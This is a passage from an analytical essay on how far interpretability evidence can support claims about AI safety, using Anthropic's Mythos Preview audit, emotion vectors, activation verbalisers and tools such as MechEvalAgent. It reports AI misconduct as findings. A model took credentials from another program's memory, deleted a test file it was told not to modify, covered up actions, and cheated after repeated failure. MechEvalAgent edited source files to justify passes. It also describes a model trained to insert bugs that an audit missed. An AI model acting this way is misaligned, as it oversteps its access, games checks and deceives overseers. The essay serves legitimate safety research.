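4. So the model is probably not hiding any.

The second premise is doubtful because the researchers measured how often the model mentioned tests, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. They also kept the steering weak enough to avoid strange outputs, which may have left some awareness of being tested. On the first premise, Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that this kind of steering would reliably expose hidden misalignment. It also did not use the steering in its most realistic test set-ups. The company relies more on records of employees using the model for real work, where there is no test to recognize.

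Doubts about a feature's label also matter more for a safety argument than for a decision to investigate. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain deception. If a "deception" feature is correctly labelled, it is active in 80% of these and in 10% of honest transcripts. If the label is wrong, it is active in 10% of each. The table shows the chance that a transcript is deceptive.

| Confidence in the label | Feature active | Feature inactive |
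|---|---|---|
| Certain | 30% | 1.2% |
| 0.64 | 22% | 2.6% |

With the less certain label, an active feature is still a good reason to read the transcript, but the risk that remains when the feature is inactive has more than doubled. Checking more transcripts with the same feature won't reduce the doubt about the label, because any error in the label would affect all of them.

### What outsiders can check

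Outsiders could not repeat the Mythos experiments. They had no access to the activations, and the researchers had used several early versions of the model. One of the methods was new, and Anthropic left the details of its training for a later paper.

Outsiders can still check what a laboratory publishes for gaps and inconsistencies, which takes little effort and sometimes finds errors. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, for example, Hong says that the reproduction met 9 of 11 criteria, but the table shows 10 passes. Readers can notice this because Hong published the result for each criterion.

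Other researchers can also test a claim on an open model, as Hong did after finding that Anthropic had not released its code. Generating 205,200 stories took about 16 hours on two graphics processors, so a small group could run a similar test. The results are evidence about whether the claim holds across models, but they cannot reveal a mislabelled feature in Claude.

A developer can give outsiders access without publishing anything. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own use of Claude. Anthropic says the exercise revealed several new weaknesses, none as severe as those it already knew about. The company redacted parts of its public risk report but planned to show the full text to some external reviewers, who would also comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. These arrangements check the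 monitoring and the written argument, but they do not test whether a feature's label correctly describes what the feature represents.

Developers could extend this kind of access to causal feature claims by running experiments that outsiders design. An outside group would send prompts, control directions, a scoring rule and a prediction, and the developer would return the outputs. The group would choose the experiments but would have to trust the developer to run them honestly. In principle, this could test every component claim except generality, using the original model and without the developer releasing its weights.

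### Three methods in one laboratory

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview with SAE features, emotion vectors and activation verbalisers. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to take an activation as input and describe its content in words. Anthropic built one from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and warns that its descriptions may include made-up details. The company treats repeated mentions of a concept at several tokens as solid evidence that the activations represent that concept.

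The SAE features and the verbaliser's output agreed in some episodes. In one, the model lacked the credentials to complete a coding task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. An SAE feature for security risks became active, and the verbaliser's output described an attempt to extract secrets. Anthropic acknowledges that neither method gave clear evidence that the model regarded its actions as wrong.

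In another episode, the methods disagreed. The model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify. The verbaliser described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They sided with the verbaliser and suggested that their SAE was too small to have learned the feature. They may be right, but the instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbaliser could have inferred a grader from that. If researchers count a second method's agreement as confirmation but attribute its disagreement to a weakness in that method, it cannot count against the first. The researchers could instead train a larger SAE, or remove the mention of a reward and check whether the verbaliser still describes a grader. They also did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

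Agreement on selected cases can also be misleading. To detect awareness of tests, the researchers compared the verbaliser with a difference-of-means probe, which they found noisy and only weakly correlated with it. They then presented four cases that both methods had flagged, with the probe in its strongest 5%. The verbaliser's results and the model's own words together indicated awareness of a test in 7.6% of turns. If one method flags 5% of turns, another flags 7.6% and the two are unrelated, they will still both flag

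0.05 × 0.076 = 0.0038,

or about 4 turns in every 1,000. A large audit will therefore contain many agreeing cases by chance. It would be more informative to know how far the overlap exceeded this number.

The verbaliser passed a useful control, indicating awareness of a test in only seven (0.3%) of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions. But the tests were more dramatic than ordinary coding, with threats of shutdown and discoveries of wrongdoing, so the verbaliser may have been responding to the drama. Anthropic accepts that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

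*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), by an outside physicist, points out that the company did not report all three methods on the same episodes. For two episodes in which the model covered up what it had done, the company reported SAE features and verbaliser descriptions but no emotion vectors. For episodes in which the model kept failing at a task and then cheated, the company reported emotion vectors but no SAE features.

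The gap matters because the emotion results have two possible explanations. The vectors may track states that work like emotions and drive behaviour. Or they may pick up part of how the model represents its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching, because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris argues that the second explanation better fits an apparent conflict in the system card. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, yet in the failed tasks the "desperate" vector's activation rose before the model cheated. Non-emotion persona vectors such as "perfectionist" had the same protective effect as "paranoia".

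Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the two cover-ups. If the vectors stay flat while features for concealment are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of behaviour. That alone would make the test valuable, but it would not settle which explanation is right, because a model could have emotion-like states that drive cheating and play no part in concealment. The situational explanation can also fit almost any pattern until someone says in advance which situations should activate which vectors. Peiris makes the same complaint about the emotional explanation.

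Peiris did not run any new experiments. Only Anthropic can run these experiments, and she notes that it may already have the results.

A laboratory that uses three methods can check one method against another, but it can't replace a second group. Using several methods protects against a quirk of SAEs or of emotion vectors, but not against bias in how the laboratory chose its episodes. It often looked for transcripts where worrying features were unusually active, then kept the most concerning ones. The methods also rely on Claude. One Claude model wrote the stories behind the emotion vectors, another became the verbaliser, and a Claude-based system sorted the transcripts. An outside group with only one method could avoid the selection bias by choosing episodes at random and reporting every result.

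Outside groups sometimes have the last problem too. Hong used Claude to write the code for the reproduction, and Peiris used it to check facts and help draft the paper.

### Reasons for trust and doubt

A model's developer can run analyses that nobody else can. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the same model before post-training and searched the training data for phrases that accompanied bad behaviour. This search sometimes explained the behaviour when internal features did not. Anthropic also has long experience with these methods, and its researchers developed several of them.

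A laboratory can also test its methods on models whose flaws it already knows. In a recent exercise described by Anthropic, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit missed this behavior, but its monitoring system caught it. Anthropic counts its earlier exercises as successes, though in one of them an automated audit identified only seven of ten models with planted quirks. A laboratory can use such exercises to measure how often its audits miss something, which it cannot do with a collection of striking episodes.

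The system card reports other inconvenient results. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse to search for credentials, although one might have expected it to search harder. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and the researchers struggled to link changes in behaviour to particular features.

These disclosures help readers judge how much the company leaves out. In the earlier worked example, one successful study raised confidence from 0.30 to 0.64. If the laboratory had run five analyses and would have published any success, confidence would rise only to 0.48, or to 0.38 with ten analyses. Readers usually don't know how many analyses a laboratory ran, so a list of failures is useful even if nobody can confirm that it is complete.

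The developer still has an interest in the outcome, because it gains from releasing a model and its interpretability team gains from having methods that appear to work. These incentives do not show that a result is wrong, but they make researchers more likely to favour the result they want where the analysis leaves room for judgement. It seems reasonable to trust a developer's report that steering changed its own model if the report describes proper controls. The developer's interpretation of the feature deserves less trust, and a conclusion that the model is safe deserves the least, because it depends on many such interpretations and on the methods having missed nothing.

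### The global workspace finding

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found a small set of patterns in Claude, which it calls the J-space, that correspond to concepts the model can put into words and use in many tasks. When "France" is active there, for instance, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. Anthropic compares the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscientific theory makes information available throughout the brain. The finding has already received some outside scrutiny.

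Outside groups have tested parts of this finding, but not in Claude. Anthropic published a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. According to the introduction, one of them, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of "some of our findings" on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, also reproduces a small example on an open model. These tests are relevant to whether the finding holds in other models, but the claim about what Claude loses without its J-space still depends on Anthropic's own experiments.

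The finding also received criticism before publication. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and that the report changed partly in response. Most single-laboratory results receive less criticism before publication. Such comments can correct an argument or prompt a missing analysis, but the laboratory still carries out the experiments.

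### Proposed standards

Lan and colleagues want continuous public reviewing. Researchers would use a shared platform to post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time, and the platform would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Practices that proved useful would become guidelines, much as biologists agreed on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments. Lan and colleagues deliberately offer no detailed rules yet and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

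The platform would preserve many small results that now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. But it depends on people taking part, and they may ignore dull claims. It also can't provide access to a closed model. Someone could post Peiris's criticism there, but the missing measurements would have to come from Anthropic.

Automated checking relies less on researchers' goodwill, but it needs more material from the study, such as its code. *The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, a system that reads a study's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist on coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. The researchers tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures the judges had found, and 51 they had missed. When it could not run code, agreement fell to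 about 45%.

The human judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge. Some of the 51 extra failures may also be trivial, because the system often flagged repeated blocks of code that the judges considered acceptable. But it also found serious problems, such as a report of strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A human assessment took 2.2 hours on average, while the system typically took less than half an hour for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by people.

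MechEvalAgent would miss errors that working code reproduces, such as a feature that tracks length because of the texts it was derived from. The system also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

Mahale proposes a rule for claims that companies file with regulators. The company lists every analysis that a competent researcher could defend, with a citation for each option. A fixed program then turns each result into a statement. The company may file the most common statement if its share of the analyses is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of disagreement. For the steering study with 36 combinations, 33 successes would give a share of 92%, which is enough if α is 10% but not if it is 5%. In Mahale's own study, the most common statement about GPT-2 had a share of 41%. When the choice was between only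 two, much vaguer statements, the more common one still had a share of only 73%.

Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. However, a claim can pass even if the analyses agree on something that isn't real. Mahale's large random circuits, which always led to the same statement, would pass with a share of 100%. Analyses that all use the same confounded texts could also pass. The rule therefore needs a comparison with random circuits or scrambled labels. A company could also list only the analyses that favour its claim, and someone still has to choose α, which should be smaller when errors are more serious.

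AI agents could run many more replications than people can, but they may recall published answers instead of deriving them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what the components of six published circuits do. The agent appeared competitive with human experts. But when the researchers asked the model directly about one of the circuits, it listed the components and their roles from memory. The agent's possible reliance on memory was easy to overlook because it had not mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used different terms and made some mistakes.

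The agent relied to some extent on the experimental evidence, not only on memory. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random values into the experimental results, its accuracy changed little at first but fell substantially once random values made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent also raised doubts about a published description of an attention head. Earlier researchers had said that the head attends to the previous token, but in a check of 150 texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Grading the agent against the literature would have marked this disagreement as the agent's mistake.

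One remedy would be to renumber the attention heads within each layer, which does not change what the model computes. An agent that relied on memory would then assign the old roles to the wrong heads. Another remedy would be to use findings that appeared after the agent was trained.

MechEvalAgent and Mahale's rule both require running the model, so outsiders could not have applied either to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could apply them itself and publish the output.

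### Minimum evidence for different purposes

The following table is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. It gives the minimum evidence that would make it reasonable to rely on a result for each purpose, and "none" means that the purpose does not depend on that claim. The Mythos results easily meet the requirements in the first row. They would come closer to meeting those in the second if Anthropic published how often the features are active in harmless transcripts. They do not meet those in the last row, and Anthropic does not rely on them alone to call the model safe.

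| Purpose | Effect | Specificity | Content | Use | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test next | One steering result | None | A plausible label | None | None |
| Selecting transcripts for people to read | None | None | Known rates of misses and false alarms on new texts | None | The same rates in the version that the developer monitors |
| Steering a product | A result on new prompts, including the share that move the wrong way | Matched controls and tests for side effects | None | None | The same result in the released version |
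| Explaining why a model acted | A result that holds across most defensible analyses | Matched controls made by the same procedure | Texts that separate the concept from its companions | Ablation, with a search for backup mechanisms | Evidence from the version that acted |
| Calling a model safe because a feature is inactive | A replication on the original model that outsiders ran or designed | Matched controls that outsiders chose | A low rate of misses on models with planted flaws | Evidence that the behaviour does not occur without the feature | The same results in the released version under realistic conditions |
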